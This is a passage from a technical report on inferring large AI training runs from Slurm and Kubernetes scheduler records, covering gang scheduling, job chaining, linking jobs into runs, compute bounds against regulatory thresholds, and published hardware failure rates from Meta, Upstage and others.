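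The scheduler treats separate pod groups independently, even if they come from the same Workload. This is a problem for a job with several kinds of pod. In an example from Kubernetes, four worker pods and one driver pod have to start together. If the workers and the driver were in separate groups, the workers could start and then wait for a driver that has no node.

Kubernetes 1.37 introduced the CompositePodGroup, a group of groups, as an alpha feature. In one example, the worker group has a minCount of 4, the driver group has a minCount of 1, and the composite group above them has a minGroupCount of 2, so the scheduler places all five pods or none. Composite groups can contain other composite groups, and each level can have its own topology constraint, such as one zone for the whole job and one rack for the workers.

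The same arrangement could describe a very large training job. Sixteen groups of 128 single-node pods, with a minGroupCount of 16, would need all 2,048 nodes before any pod started. With a minGroupCount of 14, the job could start on 1,792 nodes. An investigator would have to read the whole tree to find the minimum, because no single group contains the total.

### The traces of a simultaneous start

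The table lists what each system can record about such a start and why else the same trace might appear.

| Trace | Slurm | Kubernetes | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One start time for many nodes | One Start value for the whole job | The time at which the pod group first met its minimum | Any large parallel program |
| A declared minimum | ReqNodes | minCount and minGroupCount | Simulations and some AI services |
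| A long wait, then a simultaneous start | The gap between Eligible and Start | The gap between the group's creation and its placement | Low priority or a used-up quota |
| Other jobs stopped to make room | Jobs on the same nodes that end as PREEMPTED or REQUEUED just before the start | A DisruptionTarget condition on the evicted groups | Any urgent job |

Slurm records a single start time even for a two-node job, so the start time is almost no evidence of training. It does show that the nodes were available to the job at the same time. This matters when estimating the job's size, because a project that used 2,000 nodes one after another could have the same total node-hours as one that used them all at once.

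Kubernetes has improved its equivalent by replacing version 1.36's PodGroupScheduled condition with PodGroupInitiallyScheduled in the current design. Once the new condition turns true, it stays true and keeps its timestamp, even if the group later loses pods. The timestamp therefore shows when the group was first placed, until someone deletes the Job and the pod group with it.

A declared minimum is stronger evidence that the pods depend on one another, because someone, or a tool acting for them, had to request it. It does not show what the pods compute, since Kubernetes pod groups are meant for both training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). According to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 22, 2026* (2026), version 1.38 adds alpha support for the same kind of scheduling in Deployments, which operators use to run services.

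A job's waiting time doesn't show why it waited. The invented Slurm job described earlier became eligible at 09:00 and received 512 nodes at 11:30, which could mean that nodes were scarce or that the job had a low priority. To find the cause, an investigator can use the start times, end times and node lists in other jobs' rows to work out how many nodes were free at each moment. If 600 suitable nodes were empty from 09:30, the job was probably waiting for something else, such as its user's quota.

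Preemption is the most informative of these traces, though it appears mostly in the records of other people's jobs. According to SchedMD, Slurm's requeue mode puts a preempted job back in the queue if it can and otherwise cancels it. If 30 jobs on nodes n0001 to n0512 all stopped at 11:29 and the large job started on those nodes a minute later, the operator's rules evidently ranked the large job above the other 30. Frontier training might well have that rank, but so might an urgent weather forecast. In Kubernetes, a user can set a pod group so that the scheduler may evict it only as a whole, and 512 pods that stop together may then be one preempted job.

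### A customer who never queues

A company that rents a whole cluster for its own training doesn't compete with other users for nodes. When it submits a job for 2,048 nodes, they are already free, so the Slurm record has one start time as usual, but no wait and no preempted jobs.

On Kubernetes, even the declared minimum may be missing. If enough nodes are free, a scheduler that places pods one at a time will still place all of them, taking about 20 seconds for 2,048 pods at an assumed rate of 100 pods a second. Distributed training software commonly waits until every expected node has made contact before it takes the first step, so the job still gets the simultaneous start it needs without help from the scheduler.

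The customer could also hold the nodes as one long Slurm allocation and launch work inside it. Slurm's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes running a batch job in an existing allocation, but Slurm releases the allocation when that job ends. A customer who launched the training directly with srun could keep the allocation and restart the program after each crash. The database would then hold one job that lasted for weeks, with each start recorded as a step.

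Searching for long waits or preemption would therefore tend to find large jobs on shared clusters but miss them on dedicated ones. This is a serious weakness because frontier model developers are among the customers most likely to have a cluster to themselves.

### A minimum far below the full size

If a job has 2,048 single-node pods and a minCount of 256, the scheduler may start 256 pods together and add the rest over the next two days. This still meets the definition of gang scheduling, but only an eighth of the job is guaranteed to start together. The pod group's timestamp gives the time of the first placement, while the other pods' start times are spread over the two days.

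Anyone who read minCount as the job's size would underestimate it by a factor of eight. The number of pods that actually ran is a better measure, and it can be counted from the pod objects while they exist. Setting minCount to 1 removes the guarantee, although the policy is still called "gang". A customer who wanted to avoid attention could set a low minimum on a nearly empty cluster and lose little, because the pods would start almost together anyway.

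Slurm's node ranges cause a milder version of the same error. If a job requests 256 to 2,048 nodes, the ReqNodes field shows only 256, but AllocNodes shows the number actually allocated for as long as the record is kept.

### One run submitted as many jobs

An engineer could also submit a 2,048-node run as 16 jobs of 128 nodes each and have their programs connect over the network. Each job would hold 1,024 accelerators, so a search for jobs with more than 4,000 would miss all of them, although the run used 16,384.

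Splitting the run into separate jobs brings back the deadlock. Slurm allocates each job as a whole, but by default it treats the jobs as independent. If two runs of six such jobs each share a cluster with room for ten, each run can end up with five jobs running and the sixth in the queue, as jobs A and B did with single nodes. Slurm's heterogeneous jobs avoid this by starting several components together, and the records show a shared job number for them. A composite group serves the same purpose in Kubernetes, though a customer with a dedicated cluster needs neither feature.

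Without such a link, an investigator would have to notice that one user had started 16 jobs of the same size at almost the same time. Many harmless projects produce the same pattern. A team testing 16 settings for a small model may submit 16 jobs of the same size, which will start together if enough accelerators are free.

A delayed start can help distinguish separate tests from a synchronous run split across several jobs. If 15 jobs start and one more waits for three hours, the tests start working immediately, while the parts of a synchronous run sit idle until the last part starts. The scheduler records the 15 jobs as running in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring how busy the accelerators were during those three hours.

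## Runs that last for weeks and span many jobs

A two-month training run usually appears in a scheduler's records as dozens of shorter jobs, which an investigator has to link together.

### Why one run becomes many jobs

Many operators limit how long a job may run, so that no user can hold machines indefinitely. Meta's research clusters, for example, have a limit of seven days. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre raised its limit to 48 hours to train Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs once the system was working well. Under a 48-hour limit, a run of that length needs at least 45 jobs, even if nothing fails.

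Slurm stops a job at its time limit even if the last checkpoint is an hour old, and extending a running job's limit requires administrator access. *An Autonomy Loop for Dynamic HPC Job Time Limit Adjustment* (2025) describes a program that has this access, predicts a job's next checkpoint from the times of earlier ones, and either extends the limit or cancels the job early. On a cluster that used it, the status CANCELLED could mark a routine pause in a healthy run.

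Faults and engineers' decisions end many jobs before the limit. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) lists the main reasons at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok: hardware or software fails, a higher-priority job takes the machines, or a new training method shows no quick improvement. Sometimes the model's error suddenly rises, and engineers restart several times from an earlier checkpoint while they look for the cause. One job on 4,864 GPUs had 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging.

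New stages of training also divide a run into separate jobs. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on sequences of about 4,000 tokens for most of its pretraining. It then moved to sequences of 32,000 and 100,000 tokens, with different batch sizes. A further stage, which Upstage calls mid-training, used another 1.15 trillion tokens on the same infrastructure. Moving to a new stage usually means stopping the program and restarting it with new settings. The scheduler's records would show another job of the same size, with nothing to mark the new stage.

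### Resubmission by hand and by dependency

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its Salamandra models on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer with 1,120 nodes of four H100s each. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives effective training times of 36 days for the 2-billion-parameter model and 49 days for the 7-billion-parameter model. It estimates about 215 days for the 40-billion-parameter model, which was still in training. Hardware failures made the real times somewhat longer.

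Training began before the supercomputer had opened to other users, when faulty GPUs, maintenance and performance tests were more likely. Whenever an error stopped the training, someone had to submit a new job by hand. After the supercomputer opened, each new job also had to queue until enough nodes were free. The gap before each new job therefore depended on how soon someone noticed the failure and how busy the machine was.

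The Salamandra team recommends using Slurm's job dependencies to reduce this manual work. A dependency holds a job until other jobs meet a stated condition. SchedMD defines several types, and four are useful for long runs.

| Dependency | When the waiting job may start |
|---|---|
| afterany | The named jobs have ended, for whatever reason |
| afterok | The named jobs have ended with exit code zero |
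| afternotok | The named jobs have failed, timed out or lost a node |
| singleton | All earlier jobs with the same name and user have ended |

NCSA's *Job Dependencies and Contraints*, a guide from a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, includes a short script that submits three jobs in a row and uses afterany to make each later job wait for the previous one to end. This dependency type suits training because the next job should start whether the last one crashed or ran out of time. With afterok, Slurm would never start the next job after a crash, even if the crashed job later went back in the queue and succeeded.

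The Apertus team used Slurm's singleton dependency. After passing a basic startup check, each job submitted the next one, which waited in the queue until the current job ended. A few minutes before the time limit, Slurm signaled the running program to save a checkpoint and exit.

Slurm removes a dependency from a job once the condition is met, so an investigator may have to infer the dependency. If the user typed it on the command line, as in NCSA's script, it remains in the SubmitLine field. If the user wrote it inside the batch script, it is kept only if the operator stores batch scripts.

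Submission and eligibility times are a more dependable sign of chaining. A chained job typically enters the queue while its predecessor is running and becomes eligible at about the time the predecessor ends. In a chain like the one for Apertus, each submission should come minutes after the previous job's start. This pattern is good evidence that someone meant the jobs to follow one another, but weak evidence of training, since people who run long simulations face the same time limits and chain their jobs in the same way.

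### The records of the Solar Open cluster

*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyses the cluster on which Upstage trained Solar Open. Lablup makes the cluster's scheduler, which starts either all of a multi-node job or none of it. The cluster had 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs across 63 nodes, eight per node. Training used 60 nodes at a time and left three as spares. The cluster is far below frontier scale, but the study gives an unusually full account of how one long run was divided into jobs.

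Lablup's unit of record is the session, which corresponds roughly to one attempt at a job.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Multi-node training sessions in 73 days | 224 |
| Share of the time with a 60-node session present | 96.6% |
| Longest session | 222.9 hours (9.3 days) |
| Chains of automatic retries | 12, with 73 attempts in total |
| Gap before an automatic retry | Median of 11 minutes, with the middle half at 10–11 minutes |
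| Gap before a manual restart | Median of 2 minutes, with a range of 0–430 minutes |

The longest session covered only 13% of the period, and the average session lasted about seven and a half hours. Occupancy, the share of a period in which a job of at least a chosen size is running, was 96.6%. This figure is much more revealing than the length of any session because it shows that someone was using 480 GPUs together on this cluster almost all the time for ten weeks, even though the individual sessions were much shorter.

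Most of those sessions did no training. Lablup's analysis of recoveries covers only 22 sessions that trained. Staff started 104 sessions by hand, and 13 of them reached training. The rest failed during startup, for example because the nodes could not communicate. The number of sessions therefore greatly overstates how often training was interrupted. Occupancy also overstates the time spent training, because a session holds its 60 nodes even while it is failing to start.

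The 12 retry chains show that a scheduler can record many jobs while a run makes no progress. Training resumed after a retry in four of the chains. In three others, the first attempt reached training but every retry failed, and in the remaining five, no attempt reached training. One chain failed 30 times in a row after 25.4 hours of successful training. Those failures would appear in the scheduler's records as a long series of short 60-node jobs.

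Lablup compares the 33.3% success rate of automatic retry chains with the 12.5% rate for manually started sessions. That comparison favours automation, because a chain counts as a success if any retry works, and the chains averaged six attempts. Recovery times are a fairer test. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic retries restored training and 3.3 hours when staff did, although only four recoveries were automatic, compared with 17 manual ones.

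Lablup also says the failed chains took up about 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of total training time. The unit must be wrong, because the training time in its data was 1,294 hours, and 2.7% of that is 35 hours of the whole 60-node job, or about 16,800 GPU-hours.

The 11-minute gaps came from a setting that made the scheduler wait about ten minutes before each retry. Gaps this regular show that software restarted the job, and they help connect the attempts. Manual restarts were usually quicker but much less regular. An investigator who joined only sessions less than an hour apart would link the automatic retries but could split the run wherever staff took more than an hour to respond.

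High occupancy can identify a customer who needs a closer look, but it does not prove that the sessions belonged to one run. A team that ran a hundred unrelated 60-node experiments back to back would produce the same figure. Occupancy is also less useful on a shared machine, where a run may spend days in the queue between jobs. Deciding which jobs belong together requires other evidence.

### A procedure for joining jobs into a run

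With Slurm records, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Retrieve every attempt, including the rows that the default query hides, and group the attempts by job number.
2. Choose a minimum size well below the size of interest. The largest Salamandra model sometimes trained on a quarter of its usual number of GPUs, so a quarter is a reasonable starting point.
3. Sort each account's jobs by start time. For each job, list the possible successors, which are jobs that started after it ended and within a chosen window. Three days would cover the slowest manual recovery at Lablup's site, which took 53 hours.
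4. Compare the possible successors by node count, node list, name, working directory and signs of a dependency. Join the jobs if several clues agree.
5. If two successors fit about equally well, keep both versions of the run.
6. For each version, add up the accelerator-hours and calculate the occupancy.

On a shared cluster, the gap in step 3 should run from the end of one job to the submission of the next, because the time a job waits for nodes is weak evidence of whether the two are related. A job submitted ten minutes after a crash may wait two days to start. If the user submitted the second job before the first ended, the gap counts as zero.

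| Clue | What it is worth | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same account | Narrows the search, but is weak by itself | One account covers many projects, or one run uses several accounts |
| Similar node count | Strong where few jobs are that large | The run changes size, or another run has the same size |
| Overlapping node lists | Strong if each job uses a small part of the cluster | Jobs that nearly fill a cluster always overlap |
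| Short gap | Moderate, but stronger if the same gap keeps recurring | Nights, weekends and maintenance lengthen the gap |
| Same or related name | Strong if the name is specific | Users rename jobs, or call all of them "train" |
| Dependency | The best evidence that someone planned the sequence | Many users resubmit by hand, and Slurm removes the dependency |

Overlapping node lists are stronger evidence that two jobs are related when each job fills less of the cluster. If a scheduler picked *n* nodes at random from a cluster of *N*, two unrelated jobs would share about *n*²/*N* nodes. On MareNostrum 5, two 64-node jobs would share about four, so an overlap of 60 would be striking, but two 512-node jobs would share about 234 by chance. Real schedulers often favour nodes that are close together, which makes unrelated jobs overlap more than this.

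On the Solar Open cluster, the node lists would have been nearly identical even if every session had trained a different model, so their similarity was almost no evidence that sessions belonged to the same run. Any two sets of 60 nodes chosen from 63 have at least 57 in common. Operators also kept suspect nodes out of the training by running single-node sessions on them, and three nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

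Node count is an unreliable way to identify a run in the Salamandra records for a different reason, which is that separate models sometimes used the same number of GPUs. The 2-billion-parameter model used 256 GPUs. The 7-billion model normally used 512 but sometimes dropped to 256, while the 40-billion model switched between 2,048 and 512 depending on how many nodes were available. Someone who grouped jobs by size alone could therefore attach a 512-GPU job from the 40-billion model to the 7-billion model's run.

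Matching jobs by exact size can also hide a run that exceeds a legal threshold. The invented 30-day run described earlier doubled its number of nodes after day 16. If an investigator treated that change as the start of a new run, the two parts would come to about 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Both are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which the whole run exceeds.

Job names can help link jobs when a run changes size, but names change too. Lablup grouped consecutive sessions with the same task name into retry chains. Its timeline divides the training into versions labelled b200_v2 to b200_v5. If a customer put labels like these in its job names, exact matching would split the work into four runs. Matching only the first part of the name would join them, but it might also include a version that engineers had abandoned before restarting from scratch.

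Two runs are easy to separate while both are active, because jobs that overlap in time cannot be successive parts of one run. This rule fails if a customer deliberately splits a run into simultaneous jobs. The runs are harder to separate if both stop together, perhaps for maintenance, and two jobs of the same size start the next morning. The working directory or submission command may show which job continues which run. If neither does, the investigator knows the total for the two runs but not how to divide it.

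### From accelerator-hours to a limit on computation

The total accelerator-hours of the joined jobs put an upper limit on the run's computation. If the jobs total *H* accelerator-hours and each accelerator has a peak speed of *P* operations per second, the run performed at most 3,600 × *P* × *H* operations.

Suppose a joined record shows 16,384 accelerators for 54 days, both figures from Meta's Llama 3 run. That is 16,384 × 54 × 24, or about 21.2 million accelerator-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the accelerators could perform at most about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

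The limit depends on the number format, which the scheduler does not record. An H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, which raises the limit to about 1.5 × 10²⁶. The format matters here because the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, 10²⁶, lies between the two limits. Unless the investigator knows which format the customer used, the higher limit is the safe one to use.

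Actual computation is well below either limit. Accelerators spend part of each step waiting for data from memory or from other accelerators. At the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta reported, the same 21.2 million hours would give about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, even with no interruptions.

Interruptions lower the total further, because the scheduler counts hours in which the run makes no lasting progress. On the Solar Open cluster, a session typically spent 31 minutes loading its checkpoint and data before it could train. After an abnormal end, the next session had to repeat about an hour of work on average. Failed startups and debugging add to these hours, as does training that engineers discard when they return to an earlier checkpoint.

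The Apertus figures can be used to check the size of this gap. The team estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million GPU-hours. That is an average of 312 trillion operations per second per GPU, or a little under a third of the 16-bit peak. The 6 million hours exclude time lost to failures, downtime, model loading and early performance problems, much of which a scheduler would count. The team's more realistic estimate of 90 days on 4,096 GPUs comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours, which lowers the average to about a fifth of the peak.

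Solar Open gives a similar result. Its 480 GPUs were in use for 96.6% of 73 days, so the record implies about 812,000 accelerator-hours. A B200's 16-bit peak is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the run could have performed at most about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter active for that token. With 12 billion active parameters and 19.7 trillion tokens, Solar Open needed an estimated 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

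If the 73 days cover all of pretraining, as Upstage's reported training speed suggests, the actual computation was about a fifth of the 16-bit limit. Upstage used a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and the 8-bit limit is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone with only the records therefore could not rule out a run above the EU's threshold, although the actual run used about a seventh of that amount.

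Including an unrelated job in a run raises the limit but leaves it valid, while omitting a job that belongs can push the limit below what the run actually used. An investigator who wants to rule out a run above a threshold should therefore include every job that might plausibly belong and use the highest possible peak speed. To argue that a run probably exceeded the threshold, the investigator should include only jobs with good evidence that they belong and assume a realistic speed, such as a fifth to a third of the 16-bit peak.

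## How often large runs fail and restart

A synchronous run stops when any one of its nodes fails, so a run on more nodes stops more often. Someone who knows the number of nodes, the length of the run and the failure rate of a typical node can estimate how many restarts the records should contain. The failure rate is the hardest of the three to determine, because published figures imply rates that differ by a factor of six.

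### From one node to thousands

Engineers usually state the failure rate as failures per 1,000 node-days, where a node-day is one node running for one day. At a rate of 2.3, a node fails about once every 435 days, and a job that needs 2,048 such nodes at once stops about 4.7 times a day.

With *N* nodes and *r* failures per node per day:

failures per day = *N* × *r*

mean time to failure = 1 ÷ (*N* × *r*) days

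The mean time to failure is the average time a job of a given size runs between failures. It falls as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of nodes, so doubling the nodes halves it.

The second formula follows from the failure rate of a single node. If nodes fail at random and at a constant rate *r*, the chance that one node survives for *t* days is e^(−*rt*). The chance that all *N* nodes survive is that number raised to the power *N*, or e^(−*Nrt*). This is the survival curve of a single machine with a failure rate of *Nr*, so the mean time to failure is 1/(*Nr*).

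The table applies the formula to two rates from Meta's clusters.

| Nodes | Accelerators | Time to failure at 2.3 per 1,000 node-days | Time to failure at 6.5 per 1,000 node-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,024 | 82 hours | 29 hours |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 10 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 5.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 2.5 hours | 54 minutes |
| 12,500 | 100,000 | 50 minutes | 18 minutes |

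Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* applies the same scaling to individual GPUs. If one H100 fails every 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 16,384 H100s has a failure about every three hours.

These formulas assume that every node failure stops the job, that nodes fail independently, and that *r* stays the same as a cluster grows or ages. If a broken switch cuts off 16 nodes, the job stops only once, so a rate that counted each lost node would predict too many interruptions. Software bugs don't fit the formulas either, because a bug triggered by a particular batch of data will stop the job whether it runs on 100 nodes or 10,000.

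Some nodes also fail more often than others, so operators can lower the average failure rate by removing the worst ones. *Nemotron-H* (2025), a paper on a family of Nvidia language models, describes a service that traced each failure to a component and kept the faulty node out of the next attempt. The mean time between failures was 3.3 times as long with the service on.

A customer who rents nodes may be unable to keep track of suspect ones between restarts. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the team that trained Falcon-180B on 4,096 A100s in a cloud received a new, anonymised selection of nodes at every restart, so it tested for faulty nodes each time it started. When the nodes change at each restart, overlapping node lists are also a weaker clue that two jobs belong to the same run.

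### How much training time failures cost

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes lasting progress. Kokolis and colleagues at Meta, in *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), developed a way to estimate it from a job's properties. A simple approximation is:

*E* ≈ 1 − *N* × *r* × (*R* + *T*/2) − *c*/*T*

| Symbol | Meaning | What the scheduler can record |
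|---|---|---|
| *E* | Effective training time, as a fraction | Nothing direct |
| *N* | Number of nodes | The exact number |
| *r* | Failures per node per day | An estimate, from many past jobs |
| *R* | Time from a failure until training resumes, including any wait in the queue, in days | The wait for nodes, but not the time to load the checkpoint |
| *T* | Time between checkpoints, in days | Nothing |
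| *c* | Time for which saving a checkpoint pauses training, in days | Nothing |

The run fails *N* × *r* times a day. After each failure, it spends time *R* recovering and, on average, half a checkpoint interval repeating lost work. The last term is the share of time the run spends paused to save checkpoints.

Suppose a run on 2,048 nodes takes 10 minutes to recover from a failure and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, with negligible pauses for saving. Each failure then loses an average of 25 minutes, 10 in recovery and 15 in repeated work. At 2.3 failures per 1,000 node-days, the run loses about 118 minutes a day and *E* is 92%. At 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, it loses about 333 minutes a day and *E* is 77%.

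A run loses the least time to repeated work and pauses when the time between checkpoints is *T* = √(2*c*/(*Nr*)), where *c* is the pause for each checkpoint, *N* is the number of nodes and *r* is the failure rate per node. With a pause of 10 seconds and a mean time to failure of 5.1 hours, the best interval is about 10 minutes. A run on four times as many nodes should save twice as often.

A cloud provider with only scheduler records can't calculate *E* this way, because it can't tell which running time was productive. Glenn Lockwood makes the same point in his notes on *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* about providers that can't see into the customer's software. Such a provider could still calculate occupancy, which sets an upper limit on *E*.

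### Two research clusters at Meta

Kokolis and colleagues analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, which together had about 24,000 A100 GPUs. The data covered 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. The jobs ranged from work on a single GPU to training on more than 4,000. The average job used less than 40 GPU-hours, which a job on 16,384 GPUs would use in about eight seconds.

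These clusters run health checks on their nodes. If a node fails a serious check, the scheduler removes it at once and reschedules every job running on it. If the failure is less serious, the scheduler lets the running jobs finish before it removes the node.

About 60% of the jobs completed, about 24% failed and about 10% lost their machines to higher-priority work. Most of the rest were cancelled, were requeued or ran out of time. *GPUAlert* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing failed training jobs, similarly cites studies of such clusters in which roughly 40% of jobs fail before they complete.

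Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of the jobs in Meta's clusters, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time. On average, each used about 90 times as much running time as a typical job. This fits the failure-rate formula, because a job that uses more nodes for longer has more chances to fail. In records dominated by small jobs, a hardware failure is a fairly good sign that a job was large or long, but AllocNodes and the start and end times show that directly.

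Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on 1,024 GPUs (128 nodes) ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure. That corresponds to about 24 failures per 1,000 node-days, much higher than the overall rates they report, which are 6.5 on RSC-1 and 2.3 on RSC-2. Even at the RSC-1 rate, a job of this size would run for an average of 29 hours before a failure. A few jobs that failed repeatedly might account for part of the difference, since each of their short attempts would lower the average.

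One job on these clusters failed repeatedly. The scheduler requeued it 35 times under the same job number, and it caused 548 preemptions, about 16 per requeue. By default, sacct would show one row for this job. The records of the hundreds of attempts at other jobs that it interrupted would show only that higher-priority work had preempted them.

### OPT-175B in 2021

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 A100 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 hosts in two months. For each manual restart, staff paused the run, tested the nodes, removed any that looked faulty and resumed from the last checkpoint.

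The figure of "70+" automatic restarts is an estimate. The team subtracted the number of manual restarts from the number of hosts replaced, which assumes that each restart replaced about one host. If some restarts replaced several hosts, there were fewer automatic restarts. Manual and automatic restarts together come to 105 on 124 nodes over two months, or about 14 per 1,000 node-days.

The interruption rate varied over time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period of Meta's records, or about 23 per 1,000 node-days. That count includes interruptions caused by infrastructure problems and other external factors as well as by hardware.

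Meta also released the 114-page logbook that the on-call engineers kept during the training. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes entries such as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI". Another entry says idle nodes cost $2,500 an hour, which helps explain why the engineers tried to restart quickly. The scheduler would record the same work as requeues and changed node lists, without the reasons.

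Some teams restarted runs because the model's error was rising, not because a machine had failed. When this happened, the OPT team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The Falcon team did something similar nine times, skipping a billion tokens of data after each sudden rise in error. On Slurm, such a restart would probably appear as a cancelled job followed by a new one.

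Lockwood estimates in *OPT-175B* that the training job was up for 52–59% of the time. He divided the total computation by the speed of the GPUs to get about 33 days of training, then compared that with the length of the run, which was 56 or 63 days according to different accounts. He used the highest speed that the team reported, so any slower periods count as downtime, and the true uptime was probably higher.

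### Llama 3 and the figure of 2.78 hours

Three years later, Meta's Llama 3 run had far more interruptions but lost much less time to them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* divides the 466 interruptions in 54 days into 47 planned ones, for work such as firmware upgrades and data changes, and 419 unexpected ones. Effective training time was above 90%, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

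If interruptions caused all the lost time, each accounted for less than 17 minutes of it on average. The same calculation for OPT-175B, using Lockwood's figures, gives five to seven hours per hardware restart. That figure is too high because it includes time lost to unstable training and slow periods, but the improvement is still large.

The 466 interruptions in 54 days average one every 2.78 hours. Other papers often quote this figure as a measure of reliability. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes it as the time between hardware failures, and *TrainMover* (2024) gives 2.7 hours as the run's mean time to failure. Both figures include the planned stops. The 419 unexpected interruptions came about every 3.1 hours, in line with the three hours given in *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling pretraining speed. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions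 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, so interruptions of this kind came about every four hours.

Someone comparing the reliability of machines should leave out planned stops, but someone predicting how many restarts a scheduler will record should include them, because a firmware upgrade can stop a job just as a broken GPU can.

If Meta used all 16,384 GPUs throughout the 54 days, the 419 unexpected interruptions come to 3.8 per 1,000 node-days. The run used only 8,192 GPUs at some stages, so the rate would be higher if any of these stages fell within those 54 days.

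### Newer rates and the gap at 100,000 GPUs

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a more recent Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. That is about nine interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours. The job used twice as many GPUs as Llama 3 but stopped only slightly more often, because the rate per server had fallen by about 40%. Its effective training time was 95–97%, so the average loss per interruption was at most about eight minutes.

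The causes had changed too.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | Newer job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| PCIe devices | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Communication timeouts | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
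| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), including other numerical errors |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Solid-state drives | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Kernel faults and system reboots | Not listed | 77 (11%) |
| Other | 62 (15%) | 20 (3%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

PCIe is the connection between a server's processors and its other components. Silent data corruption means a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The percentages here are calculated from the counts. Meta's table for Llama 3 gives 30.1% for the 148 faulty GPUs, which does not match the count.

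Meta attributes the fall in faulty GPUs to its work on specific faults and to aggressively isolating malfunctioning chips. Over the same period, problems with PCIe devices grew from negligible to the second most common cause of failures. Failure rates measured on one generation of machines may therefore not predict those of the next.

Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers. That is 80 failures a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers. At the rate from their smaller job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the same cluster would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes.

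Part of the gap may be real. A cluster of this size spans several buildings, so it needs network equipment that a smaller cluster does not. Engineers may also have had less time to find the weaknesses of newly installed machines. But the 18-minute figure appears as an estimate in the paper's introduction and as production data in a later section. The rate is also almost identical to the 6.5 that Kokolis and colleagues found on RSC-1, which would give one failure every 17.7 minutes at this scale. Meta may therefore have extrapolated from its older cluster. *From Detection to Recovery*, the study of the Solar Open cluster, cites a third estimate of roughly one failure every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Until someone publishes a count from a run of this size, a range of 18 to 50 minutes between failures seems reasonable.

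Recovery also takes longer at this scale, so *R* in the formula for effective training time isn't constant. When Meta stopped the whole job, getting machines from its private cloud again took up to five minutes. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

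After much optimisation, a full restart at 100,000 GPUs still took up to 10 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues conclude that 10 of every 18 minutes would go to recovery, which leaves an effective training time of 44%. The simple approximation does not hold for losses this large. If the 18 minutes instead count only the running time between failures, a full cycle lasts 28 minutes and effective training time is 64%, before subtracting any repeated work. Either figure is low enough to explain why Meta developed a way to keep most of the run going while one part restarts.

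### Restarts to expect in a 60-day run

Reports on smaller runs help show which failure rates are realistic. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the training run for an open model with 65 billion parameters had hardware problems almost every week, and that the team kept four spare nodes to replace failed ones. The survey that counted OPT's interruptions also gives a figure for BLOOM, an open model from 2022. The table converts these and the other published figures to the same unit.

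| Run or cluster | Nodes | What the authors counted | Rate per 1,000 node-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 48 | One or two GPU failures a week | 3–6 |
| K2 | 60 | Hardware problems almost every week | About 2.4 |
| Solar Open cluster | 63 | 17 failures in 55 days | 4.9 |
| OPT-175B | 124 | At least 105 restarts after hardware failures in two months, partly estimated | About 14 |
| Llama 3 | 2,048 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 3.8 |
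| Newer Meta job | About 4,000 | Training interruptions | 2.3 |

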